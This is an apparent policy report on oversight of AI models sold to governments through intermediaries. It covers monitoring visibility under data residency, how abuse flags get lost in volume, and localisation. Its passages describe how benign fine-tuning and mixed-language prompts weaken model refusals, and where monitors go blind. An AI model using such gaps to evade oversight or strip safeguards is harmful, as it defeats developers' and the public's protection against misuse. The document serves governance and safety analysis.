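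Data residency also affects monitoring. For any region outside the United States, OpenAI requires the customer to have approval for special abuse-monitoring controls. In the UAE, Japan, India and most other regions, this means either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. (Europe has two further options, including one that lets OpenAI's staff read flagged content.) A ministry that asks for local storage therefore gets weaker monitoring. OpenAI doesn't explain the link, but ordinary abuse logs would presumably undermine the promise to keep content in the region. OpenAI still receives account and usage data, so it could notice that a customer's traffic had tripled overnight, but it couldn't review the past content to find out why.

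On disconnected servers, the developer loses even the usage figures unless the government chooses to share them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a running model. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, and a second rater checked only seven of the twenty for readiness. The conclusion is still hard to dispute for disconnected servers, because the government running them also controls their logs.

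The table shows the usual position without special exemptions, except in the UAE row, where an exemption is a condition of the service.

| Arrangement | What is stored | Who scans it | Who may read it | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI staff | Content |
| Anthropic's own API, Fable models | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Content, if flagged |
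| Fable models on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff, if flagged | No content |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS | Software only, as far as AWS describes it | No content |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | A sample, after signs of abuse | Microsoft | Microsoft staff | No content |
| Fable models on Azure | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Content, if flagged |
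| Fable models on Vertex AI (Google-managed) | All traffic, at least 30 days | Depends on Google's terms | Depends on Google's terms | No content |
| OpenAI with processing in the UAE | No text in the abuse logs | OpenAI, request by request | Normally nobody | Account and usage data |
| Disconnected servers | Whatever the operator decides | The operator | The operator | Nothing, unless the operator shares it |

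### Ten thousand flags a day

Even a developer that can read the traffic may not know which agency sent it. Suppose the invented provider's 200 agencies each send 50,000 requests a day through its single account, 10 million in total. The developer's filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. One agency sends 100 abusive requests among its 50,000, and the filter flags 90 of them.

The developer sees about 10,090 flags that day. About 10,000 are false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 is real. Spending two minutes on each flag would take about 336 hours, a day's work for 42 people. The developer couldn't detect the abuser from the total either, because the number of false alarms would vary by about 100 from day to day by chance, enough to hide an extra 90 flags.

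Now suppose every request carries a code for the agency that sent it. An ordinary agency produces about 50 flags a day, give or take 7, while the agency misusing the model produces about 140, so the developer can identify it immediately. The developer's reviewers can read that agency's flags for the day in under five hours, and nearly two-thirds of them will be actual misuse.

Real agencies would be harder to tell apart because they don't all attract false alarms at the same rate. A police unit, for example, writes about violence far more often than a tax office does. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the police unit's requests, the unit would show about 500 flags on a day without abuse and 590 on a day with it. The developer would have to compare the unit's flag count with its counts from earlier days, which wouldn't help if the abuse began on the first day.

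The 90% catch rate is probably an overestimate as well. The checks that developers describe in most detail screen for requests for help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. Ranking people for arrest requires no dangerous knowledge, so a filter built for those risks might never flag it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers attach such codes. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, a "safety identifier" for each end user, which can be a scrambled version of an email address. Customers have a reason to include identifiers, because OpenAI can then block one person. Without them, under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the whole organisation can lose access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI applies the same thresholds to zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers, so the codes are useful even where it stores no content.

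A code for each person exposes an officer who looks up a former partner. But if a commander has ordered the abuse and 100 officers send one request each, no officer stands out. The abuse would show only in the agency's total, which is tracked with a code for each agency. Misuse by governments is often organised in this way.

Anthropic has a feature that fits resale better. Anthropic's *List User Profiles* describes a "passthrough" profile, which represents a company that buys Claude through a reseller and has fields for the company's name and country. According to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, the reseller can attach the profile's code to each request. But the feature is still in beta, the name stays blank until the reseller fills it in, and Anthropic doesn't verify the details. The definitions mention companies and individuals but not public agencies, so it isn't clear how a reseller should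 enter a ministry.

In longer chains, every intermediary has to pass the code on. Some offer this, including Vercel, a US web-hosting company whose gateway connects applications to many developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* covers codes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The codes do not reveal customers whom a seller is deliberately hiding.

### What Microsoft and Anthropic found out

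The best-known test of what a cloud company can see mainly concerned storage. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Much of the data was reportedly in the Netherlands. In May, after a review, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people, but had acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

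Microsoft ordered a second review. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in September that the reviewers had not opened the Israeli defence ministry's content, in keeping with the company's privacy commitments. They worked from Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These contained evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but continued other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity.

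Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft's own records were good enough to corroborate the journalists' story, but they had not led the company to disable the services before the story appeared. Microsoft was dealing directly with the ministry. If it had sold through a regional provider, its records might have shown only the provider's total consumption.

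Anthropic seems to have had less information in early 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that US forces had used Claude, through the software company Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not confirm this. Accounts conflict on how it learned of any such use. US officials said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid, while Anthropic said it had held only routine technical discussions with its partners. If the officials are right, Anthropic had to ask an intermediary how its own model had been used. The executive's question may be the remark to a vendor that the Pentagon later cited against the company.

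### The case against letting developers look

Governments have good reasons to keep developers from seeing their requests. These could include patients' records, tax files, informants' names and drafts of a negotiating position, which a foreign intelligence service would want. The developer is also subject to its own country's courts. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can compel a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad, so local storage alone doesn't prevent disclosure.

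Private customers raise similar objections. InfoQ quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, had barred Claude on Azure because of how the service handles data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies in regulated industries wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff, because strict rules govern who may see some of their information. A foreign ministry could object more strongly on the same grounds. A person named by an informant in the files would probably prefer that no American company read about it, but may also gain the most if somebody notices what the police are doing.

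Developers are now trying to detect patterns of misuse without reading the content themselves. OpenAI was the first to preview such a system, in August 2026. Anthropic was requiring data logs at the time, according to the headline of Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, called Private Safety Processing, which keeps a zero-data-retention customer's content on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. OpenAI can still use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer.

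Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. The flags go to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers on Bedrock have zero data retention until 31 December 2026.

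This design makes sense for a bank, because the likely culprit is a thief or a rogue employee and the bank wants to catch both. It works much less well if the customer itself is misusing the model. A police force that had ordered the rankings would receive the alert about its own conduct. In the invented chain, the alert might go to the provider instead. Someone outside the police would then see the facts, but the provider would have a contract to protect. OpenAI's design leaves the developer with a little more information. But a category and a severity score wouldn't tell OpenAI whether a police unit was planning a crime or investigating one, and the police would decide what else OpenAI could see.

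A simpler measure would address part of the problem. The provider could label its customers "agency 1" to "agency 200" and keep their names private. The developer could then see that the agency with 140 flags was agency 117, and ask the provider to investigate it, without learning which government it belonged to. The developer would have to trust the provider to label agencies consistently and to investigate when asked.

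## Who adapts the safeguards to the buyer's country, and who tests them?

A model usually needs changes, which developers call localisation, before a foreign ministry can use it. It may have to handle the local dialect, apply the country's regulations and avoid subjects its laws restrict. Each change can weaken a safeguard, sometimes unintentionally, and the company making it may not have tested the original model.

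### Four layers that someone can change

The system instructions are the quickest thing to change. The model receives this text before each conversation, and users normally don't see it. A provider might use it to have the model answer in Gulf Arabic and introduce itself as the ministry's assistant. Fine-tuning goes deeper because it changes the finished model's weights by training it on new examples. Filters are separate programs that check incoming requests and outgoing answers. A list of blocked topics is a cruder filter that gives a fixed reply to any request about a listed topic, even if the request is harmless.

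OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, assigns each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can write "system" instructions. Next come instructions from the "developer", the company using the API, and then the user's. In a resale chain, the developer would be the intermediary, such as a regional provider. The provider can therefore replace many of OpenAI's defaults, but it can't instruct the model to help someone make a bomb. It also may not know what OpenAI's system instructions contain.

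The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the models it has in use don't fully follow it, partly because no training covers every situation. The Spec's hierarchy of instructions also depends on OpenAI running the model. A partner that runs it on its own servers can write the top-level instructions itself, and a partner with open weights can retrain the model to ignore the root rules.

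The table gives the usual position, though contracts vary.

| Layer | Developer runs the model | Partner runs a closed model | Partner runs open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Developer at the top level; intermediary below it | Partner, within its contract | Partner |
| Further training | Developer, or a customer through the developer's training service | Developer; partner if the contract and the technical set-up allow it | Partner |
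| Input and output filters | Developer; intermediary can add its own | Partner, within its contract | Partner |
| Blocked topics | Developer or intermediary | Partner | Partner |

A filter can only withhold an answer, so a government that wants the model to describe events in a particular way needs instructions or further training. Instructions are easier to check, since anyone who can read them knows what the provider asked for. An outsider has to test the model to find out what further training did.

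### A ChatGPT for the UAE's government

The best-documented case, a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates, is still partly a plan. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported for the news site Semafor on 6 February that OpenAI and G42 were working on it. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the UAE's government would use it. The companies expected it to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and it might come with content restrictions. Only one source, an unnamed person who had worked on the project, said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The details weren't settled at the time.

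OpenAI would adapt an existing model with further training, because training a new one would cost too much. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available in the UAE, changed only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI planned to tell users when a restriction applied.

G42 is unlikely to act as a check on the government it serves, though a regional provider could in principle do so. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. OpenAI also has reasons to keep the relationship friendly. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion.

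OpenAI and Abu Dhabi have since announced a lot of other work. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, a report from the state news agency, covers the agreements of 2 November 2026. Under one, OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years promoting AI use in the UAE's government, businesses and schools. Another launched a project to turn government regulations into a form that AI systems can apply. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the systems check applications for permits and certificates, that each assessment can be traced to a rule, and that officials make the final decision. The first pilot, on food imports, is already running on servers in the UAE.

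The state agency's report does not mention a localised ChatGPT. According to a senior Abu Dhabi official interviewed for *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), the partnership began early in the year, around the time Semafor's story appeared, but the two projects may be separate. If the localised version is in use, neither company seems to have announced it.

### What OpenAI promises everywhere, and what it promises only to consumers

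On the day of Semafor's report, OpenAI published a statement on localisation, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It contains two sets of commitments that a quick reader could mistake for one.

OpenAI's "red lines" apply to every deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. It also will not allow them to be used for manipulation, "targeted or scaled exclusion", or eroding participation in civic processes. It commits to protecting users' privacy.

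The other commitments cover only products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. People using them should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a legal requirement forces OpenAI to leave something out, OpenAI will state in the answer what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify anything added.

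A version run for a government would presumably fall outside the consumer promises. In the Model Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require companies that use its API, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles. Even the one localised product named in the February statement, a pilot for students in Estonia, belongs to ChatGPT Edu, which schools and universities buy for their students. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning any change to the red lines or localisation.

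Suppose an Emirati official asks the government's version of ChatGPT about a jailed critic of the monarchy. OpenAI would have to mark any omission in the consumer version, but objectivity is one of the defaults that it lets customers override by explicit instruction. The customer could therefore instruct the government's model to give the official account, and no promise would require a notice. The official could still compare the answer with the consumer version's, but a resident who received a letter that the model had helped to draft would have no reason to check it that way.

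The instruction might still cross the red line on manipulation, but someone at OpenAI would have to notice it and make that judgement. The red lines are in the Spec's overview, which addresses human readers. The direct instructions to the model come later and partly overlap with the red lines, but much still depends on OpenAI knowing what its customer is doing. That is hard when OpenAI's abuse logs for the UAE contain no text.

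### When local law is the threat

Developers can't simply refuse to follow local speech restrictions, since democracies have them too. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and many democracies restrict reporting on trials or elections. The difficult cases are laws that target people for who they are or for peaceful criticism. Semafor's example was a country that prohibits promoting LGBTQ+ content. A user there who asked ChatGPT about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law.

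The harm this does depends on how broad the filter is. If a young man asks whether the police could arrest him for having a boyfriend, he needs a truthful answer. A filter that blocks the whole subject would block that warning along with the "promotion". OpenAI's commitment to safety-critical information would protect him in the consumer product. If he asked a government health service's chatbot, whether he got an answer would depend on whoever wrote its list of blocked topics.

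The danger is greater when the state is the user. Suppose a police unit asks a model to search seized messages for signs that their author is gay. A model with its original safeguards might refuse. In a country where gay sex is a crime, the police could call the request ordinary law enforcement, and a provider that had adapted the model to respect local law might have trained it not to refuse.

In an undated document, *OpenAI Principles for National Security Partnerships*, OpenAI says it does not support domestic use of its technology to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them. That would cover the seized messages. OpenAI also rules out retaliation against people "for the lawful exercise of rights", but a government that has outlawed criticism can say its critics weren't acting lawfully. Other parts of the document refer to human rights and international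 humanitarian law, which don't depend on a country's own laws.

The same principles rule out AI that makes or automatically triggers a decision to arrest someone. The police unit in the invented example might comply if an officer reads the model's ranking and makes the decision, but Anthropic's usage policy forbids the ranking without an agreed exception.

OpenAI's case for working with such governments is partly geopolitical. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane argued in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) that countries would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that OpenAI had a chance to get much of the world to use the democratic kind. The UAE was the programme's first partner. In its national security principles, OpenAI accepts that some important American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework" and says that strategic alignment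 should not settle the matter by itself. The geopolitical argument has some force if the alternative is a model with no red lines. It is much weaker if the localised model repeats the government's political line, because it is then hard to say what makes the model democratic, other than the nationality of the company that built it.

Governments want systems that reflect their own language, law and culture, and they don't want to depend on a foreign company's permission. At an event in Malaysia in May 2025, G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, said countries might rely on open-source models for some purposes, such as AI in government services, when other costs grew too high (Fortune, 2025). "Technically, this is probably as sovereign as it will get," he said. A developer that refuses a restriction may therefore lose the customer to a model that nobody can supervise from outside.

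Rights groups took up this question over search engines and social media, long before chatbots. The Global Network Initiative, which Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors, asks its member companies to interpret government restrictions narrowly and to tell users what they have blocked and on whose authority. OpenAI's consumer notices roughly meet this standard, but a government version without notices would not. Groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International go further, holding that laws against gay sex or peaceful dissent breach international human rights law, so a company that helps enforce them can't defend itself by citing them.

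This seems right to me as a limit on what a developer should build, but it doesn't settle what a developer should do about a filter that only withholds information. A user who is told that an answer leaves something out can look elsewhere, while a person whom the police have found through the model can't undo being found.

### How far further training weakens refusals

A provider can weaken a model's refusals even by training it only on harmless material, such as dialect or tax rules. Most of the public evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can train those themselves.

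*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a simple version of the experiment. The researchers trained three models with one pass through Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the safeguards, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. The models scored between 0.20 and 0.30, substantially higher than before the training. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of two models, though less than training on harmful examples did.

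The size of the effect varies a lot with the data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in their tests, but some harmless data did far more. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on nine different harmless datasets, then sent each copy 520 harmful requests. The share of requests answered without a refusal ranged from 5% to 69%, depending on the copy. They ran each version only once, so small differences mean little, but this one is too large to be noise. A provider that screens its training data for harmful content, the obvious precaution, could pass all nine datasets.

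*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found something similar in three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings selected in a particular way raised the rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The models could still detect harmful requests but had stopped refusing them.

Experiments on language resemble localisation most closely. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes work by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training on new or invented languages weakened safeguards even though the data were harmless. A model may also be adapted more than once. In the invented chain, the provider might train the model on the regional dialect, and the police unit might then have it trained on case files. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that successive rounds of training compound the damage and that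 most existing defences address only one.

Some methods limit the loss. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) tested several training methods on three models and three tasks. The methods preserved refusals well, and the best, which replays stored earlier examples during the new training, did so even when much of the new data was harmful. In the Dolly experiment, researchers also trained some copies after removing weights involved in producing harmful answers. The removal cut the harmfulness score by 88% in the smallest model but by only 32% in the largest.

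None of this evidence comes from a frontier model localised by its own developer. OpenAI can repeat its safety training after adding a dialect, and it has far more experience of doing so than a regional provider would. A provider that adapts open weights has to know about the problem and fix it by itself. In either case, a safety result for the original model is weak evidence about the adapted one.

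### Safeguards outside English

The broadest government test of safeguards in different languages is a joint exercise by institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's AI safety institute ran about 700 English prompts, and their translations into nine other languages, through two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. A third model evaluated the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its evaluations.

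Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. This was true of Mandarin and Japanese as well as languages with less training data. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

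A gap of that size can matter more than it seems. If 90% of a model's answers were acceptable in English and 80% in Malay, users would get unacceptable answers twice as often in Malay.

Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. Most results come from a single run, few people checked each language, and some translated prompts kept English names, which made them less realistic. The exercise also offers little direct guidance on the UAE's project, since Arabic was not among the ten languages and none of the five categories covered political persecution or censorship.

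Safeguards can also fail when people switch between languages within a sentence, as people in many countries do. According to the review of low-resource languages, Song and colleagues found in 2025 that mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 in 67% of cases and those of GPT-4 in 40%. Both models are old, and current ones may do much better. Still, a test only in standard Arabic, or only in English, would not reveal this weakness in a model meant for people who mix the two.

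Taking part in a joint test doesn't necessarily allow a country to test models for itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined Kenya's role in the exercise. Kenyan experts assessed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the records show no right to repeat the test. If a provider offered a Kenyan ministry an adapted model next year, the exercise would have given Kenya some experience but no access to that model.

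### Who tests the adapted version?

When the developer runs the model, it is normally also the first to test it. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers try to make it misbehave. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI has also released tests of how closely its models follow the Model Spec and published scores for successive models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes these tests.

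Those tests concern the general models. In its localisation statement, OpenAI promises to keep sharing what it learns, but it does not commit to testing each localised version, admitting outside testers or publishing results. The November announcement from Abu Dhabi describes human oversight and traceable decisions but no safety test. Traceability is useful for food imports, where the likely problem is that the model misreads a rule, but it would not help someone refused a protest permit under a rule the model read correctly.

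If a partner runs the model, the partner or the deploying government is presumably responsible for testing it, as in the Pentagon case. The law may require more of a company that becomes a "provider" by changing the model, and some proposals would require whoever adapts a model to test it again. Without such a duty, whoever runs the tests can keep the results private.

A useful test wouldn't be hard to design. The tester could put the same 1,000 questions to the original model and the adapted version, half of them harmful requests in the local dialect and half legitimate questions on subjects that local law restricts. If only the adapted version answers a harmful request, it has lost a refusal. The legitimate questions that only the original model answers would show what the government, or the provider on its behalf, has blocked. Developers could publish the results on harmful requests without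 much trouble, but a government that doesn't want to disclose what it censors would have reason to object to publishing the rest.

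## Who must act and report when something goes wrong?

Tests before launch can't show what a ministry will do with a model a year later. Suppose an interior ministry, one of the invented provider's 200 agencies, gives the model phone-location records and social media posts and asks where eleven journalists go and whom they meet. Officers use the answers to detain two of the journalists. On 1 March a newspaper reports that the ministry has been doing this since 1 January. Several companies could now act, but the law requires them to do very little.

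### Seven steps

Cybersecurity teams respond to incidents in steps. The same steps also work for responding to the misuse of a model, with compensation added at the end.

| Step | Who can do it | Who has to |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the misuse | Ministry staff; whoever can read the traffic; reporters | Developers that follow the EU's code of practice must look for signs of serious incidents |
| Confirm it | Whoever holds the logs, with help from the ministry | In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system, once the high-risk rules apply |
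| Contain it | The ministry; whoever runs the servers; usually the developer | As above; elsewhere contracts mostly give a right to suspend, not a duty |
| Preserve evidence | Whoever stores the logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU, once the rules apply |
| Notify others | Anyone who knows | Mainly the developer, for the incidents that each law lists |
| Repair the fault | Developer (model); regional provider (its filters and instructions); ministry (its own decisions) | The provider of a high-risk system in the EU, once the rules apply |
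| Compensate victims | The ministry and the companies | Whoever a court holds liable |

Reading the requests is not enough to confirm the misuse, because only the ministry knows why it made them. A question about a journalist's movements, for example, might come from detectives investigating the journalist's murder.

Containing the misuse can also destroy the evidence. If the developer suspends the ministry on 1 March, the ministry learns that it is being investigated and can delete its records. If the developer keeps its own logs for only 30 days, nearly everything from January is already gone by then. It would do better to copy the remaining logs before suspending the ministry, but the ministry can keep tracking people in the meantime.

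### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company can have more than one role. The Act's term "provider" is broader than "regional provider". It means whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

Suppose the regional provider, based outside the EU, builds the US developer's model into an assistant that checks benefit claims, and sells the assistant under its own name to a Greek city through a firm in Athens. In this sale, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The regional provider is the provider of an AI system, and also a "downstream provider", because its system contains a model. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, the Athens firm is an importer because it brings a non-EU company's product onto the EU market. Another Greek firm that resold the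 assistant would be a distributor. The city is the deployer because it uses the assistant.

The EU AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the provider. High-risk uses include many in policing, migration, employment and public benefits. Importers and distributors mainly check that the paperwork is in order and stop selling a system they believe breaks the rules. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty doesn't cover the "sensitive operational data" of police forces, so the deployers most likely to misuse a system in this way may also be able to withhold the most information.

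The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways a company or agency can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on one already on the market, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A European police force that bought a drafting assistant and began using it to profile suspects could therefore become the provider. It would then have the provider's duty to report serious incidents, including any it had caused.

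### How much training makes a new model?

Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 set a separate test for a company that retrains the underlying model. The company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if its modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Regional providers often won't know the original figure. According to the law firm Freshfields, if they can't estimate it either, they use a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one.

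Localisation is unlikely to come near the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If the regional provider trained a model with 200 billion parameters on a billion tokens of dialect and regulations, it would use about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. The fallback threshold for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, nearly 2,800 times as much.

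The European Commission set the threshold high because, according to its *General FAQ*, not every modification should count as a new model, and a small firm that teaches a model legal vocabulary shouldn't have to document it as if it had built it. But computing power is a poor guide to safety, since even a short training run on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A regional provider could weaken refusals this way without becoming the model's provider, although it might still have duties as the provider of a high-risk system.

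### What the developer must pass on

The developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. This includes the permitted uses, the technical requirements and some information about the training data. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice also commit to answering requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

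The July 2026 amendments will require more of the original provider when someone turns its existing system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. In the invented chain, a developer that knew its model confused transliterated names would have to disclose this. But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A separate duty to agree in writing on what help a model's supplier will give has no such opt-out for general-purpose models.

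*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve the problem of divided responsibility, because some risks appear only downstream. The paper is about agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, but the point applies equally to resale. The Act gives a regional provider a right to information from the developer, but gives the developer no matching right to learn what the regional provider's customers are doing.

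### When neither the seller nor the buyer is in the EU

The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* covers providers that put models or systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is "used in the Union". A sale by an Emirati company to an African ministry meets none of these conditions if the ministry uses the system in its own country. An EU company that sold a system only abroad would also generally escape the provider's duties, because those duties depend on where the system is put on the market.

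The US developer almost certainly sells the same model in the EU, and the European Commission confirms in its questions and answers that the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers based abroad. Offering a model in the EU through an API or a cloud service is enough for the rules to apply. The developer must therefore assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, even though the ministry has no duties under the Act.

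The reference to output could matter if the ministry pursues people abroad. Suppose one of the journalists flees to Berlin, and embassy staff use the model's reports to follow her. The output is then arguably used in the EU. But the Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, and an intelligence service would probably describe this work that way. The Act also exempts foreign authorities that use AI under police or judicial cooperation agreements with the EU or its members, if there are adequate safeguards for people's rights. Even without an exemption, a German regulator would probably struggle to enforce the Act against a foreign ministry.

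### What is in force in December 2026

Much of the Act described above does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the uses affected.

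The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has been able to impose fines under them since August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, notes that the amendments did not roll back anything already in force.

The EU has two separate reporting duties. Developers of systemic-risk models must already report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty under Article 73, but it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply.

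The Act requires developers to report "without undue delay", but the specific deadlines come from the code of practice, which is voluntary but offers a recognised way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it, while Meta declined. After its first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Signatories also agree to consider checking news reports, social media and incident databases, and making it easier for downstream companies and users to report to them. In the invented case, these checks or reports might lead the developer to the newspaper story.

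California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a much narrower set of events, called critical safety incidents. These include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if it leads to death or injury. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

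New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act closer to California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services power to make and enforce rules. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is still shorter than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers will have 72 hours, and must report even if they only reasonably believe an incident has happened. California gives them 15 days and requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred.

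| Rule | In force in December 2026? | What counts | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules and code of practice | Yes | Death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; breach of EU fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | Developer, to the AI Office and sometimes national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
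| EU Article 73 | Little practical effect until December 2027 | Much the same, without a separate category for cybersecurity breaches | Provider of a high-risk system, normally to the authority where the incident occurred | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Critical safety incidents | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
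| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Largely follows California | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

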